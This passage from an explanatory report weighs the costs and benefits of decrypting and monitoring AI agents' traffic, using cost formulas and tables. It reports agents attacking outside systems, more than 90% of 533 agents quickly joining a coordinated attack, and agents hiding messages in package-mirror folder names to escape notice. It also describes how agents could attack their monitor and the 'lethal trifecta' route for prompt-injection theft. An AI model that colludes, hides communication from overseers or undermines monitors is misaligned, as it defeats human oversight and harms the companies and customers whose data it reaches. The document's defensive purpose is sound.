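Nobody has published reliable values for a or m. The chance that an agent causes harm depends heavily on how a company runs it. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that running a model with Codex's normal instructions and surrounding program could cut its tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in OpenAI's test setup. An estimate of a from one setting could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

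Agents can also fail together. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. In the example, 200 agents with a 2% chance each of causing harm would average four incidents a year. Those incidents could happen separately, or all 200 agents could cause harm in one year out of 50, at a cost of $10 million, with no incidents in the other 49. A company that plans for four small incidents a year will be unprepared for 200 in the same year.

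The value of m is just as uncertain. LiteLLM's customers faced two malicious releases in 2026, which suggests that 3% may be too low for a company that installs updates immediately. m also depends on C, because attackers who choose their targets will put more effort into a gateway that holds more. Dividing the gateway is therefore more useful than the earlier calculation implied. If holding less reduced each cell's chance of compromise from 3% to 1%, the expected loss would fall from $150,000 to $50,000. This reduction would not apply to attackers who scan the whole internet for default passwords, because they don't choose targets by how much they hold.

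The share of harm prevented, d, depends on whether the monitor notices a problem and whether anyone responds in time. If the monitor detects 80% of incidents and the company stops 75% of those, d is 60%, as in the example. If the staff on call let the agents continue, as OpenAI's did in June, d is close to zero no matter how good the detector is.

An agent that acts against its overseer may also attack the monitor, so the monitor may be least reliable when the company needs it most.

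The comparison is still useful because some conclusions hold even when the estimates are far off. Suppose a could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, and m from 1% to 10%. The yearly benefit then ranges from $30,000 to $480,000. With $5 million at stake, the expected loss ranges from $50,000 to $500,000, so either could be larger. With $1 million at stake, the expected loss ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, so the gateway is worthwhile for most combinations of a and m. A company can't do much to narrow the ranges for a and m, but it can reduce the amount at stake by listing the credentials and data its monitor holds and removing some of them.

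The formula leaves out storage, staff time and the work lost to false alarms, all of which count against monitoring. It also leaves out what a company learns from an incident. If transcripts show why an agent misbehaved, the company can fix the cause and lower *a* in later years. *C* should include customers' losses even when the company would not have to pay for them, because leaving them out would bias the calculation towards collecting customers' data.

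### Which traffic to decrypt

A company can usually choose an option between full decryption and no monitoring, such as recording only metadata. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a metadata-only monitor would prevent 35% of the harm and that an attacker who compromised it could cause a $200,000 loss. The table assumes a 3% chance of compromise for every monitor.

| Monitor | Harm prevented | Expected loss | Net benefit |
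|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | $70,000 | $6,000 | $64,000 |
| Decryption, broad credentials | $120,000 | $150,000 | −$30,000 |
| Decryption, narrow credentials | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

Decryption prevents $50,000 more harm than metadata alone. It adds $144,000 to the expected loss if the credentials are broad but only $24,000 if they are narrow, so it is worth the risk only with narrow credentials. The same test applies to each kind of traffic separately, which is worth decrypting only if the content would prevent enough extra harm to justify the extra loss.

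Decrypting an agent's traffic is most useful when the agent could steal data and the destination alone would not reveal the theft. The Frontier Model Forum describes a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find a secret and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft is much harder, and the case for decryption is weaker.

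Applied to an agent's main kinds of traffic, this reasoning gives the following starting point.

| Traffic | What to inspect or record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and any available reasoning | Content, which the agent program copies and encrypts for the security team | Motives may appear nowhere else, and copying requires no interception |
| Requests to services the company runs, such as a package mirror | The service's own request log | The service already receives the requests in readable form |
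| Outside traffic from an agent with private data and untrusted input | Decrypted content, checked and then discarded unless suspicious | An allowed destination can still receive stolen data |
| Public websites visited by an agent with no private data | Destination, time and volume | The agent has little to leak |
| Banks, payroll and health services | Destination, time and volume, plus the service's own audit log | Decryption would give the monitor passwords and personal records |
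| Connections between sandboxes that should be isolated | Every attempt, without its content | The attempt is itself a warning |

The package mirror shows why knowing a connection's destination is sometimes not enough. OpenAI's agents were supposed to contact Artifactory, so a list of connections would have looked normal apart from the volume. The agents hid their messages in folder names, which the mirror stored. A program that checked the mirror for strange folder names, or for agents creating folders when they should only have been installing packages, could therefore have found the board without a decrypting proxy.

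For outside traffic, the third row covers downloads as well as uploads, since an agent can put a customer's name into the address of a page it requests. Discarding the content after each check prevents a later intruder from reading old requests, though an intruder who is present during a check can still read the request being checked. It also leaves investigators with only metadata for any theft the check missed. A company that finds this unacceptable can keep the content for a few days, but should then count those days' data in C.

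Limiting what the agent can reach is often easier than inspecting what it sends. The agent working on issue 412 had all three parts of the trifecta: it had access to the customer database, read text that any stranger could have written, and could post to a public site. A support engineer could instead look up the affected customer's export settings and give the agent only those, with the customer's name removed. If the project's code is also public and the access token covers only that project, the agent has almost nothing worth stealing, and monitoring only the metadata of its connection to the code host is enough.
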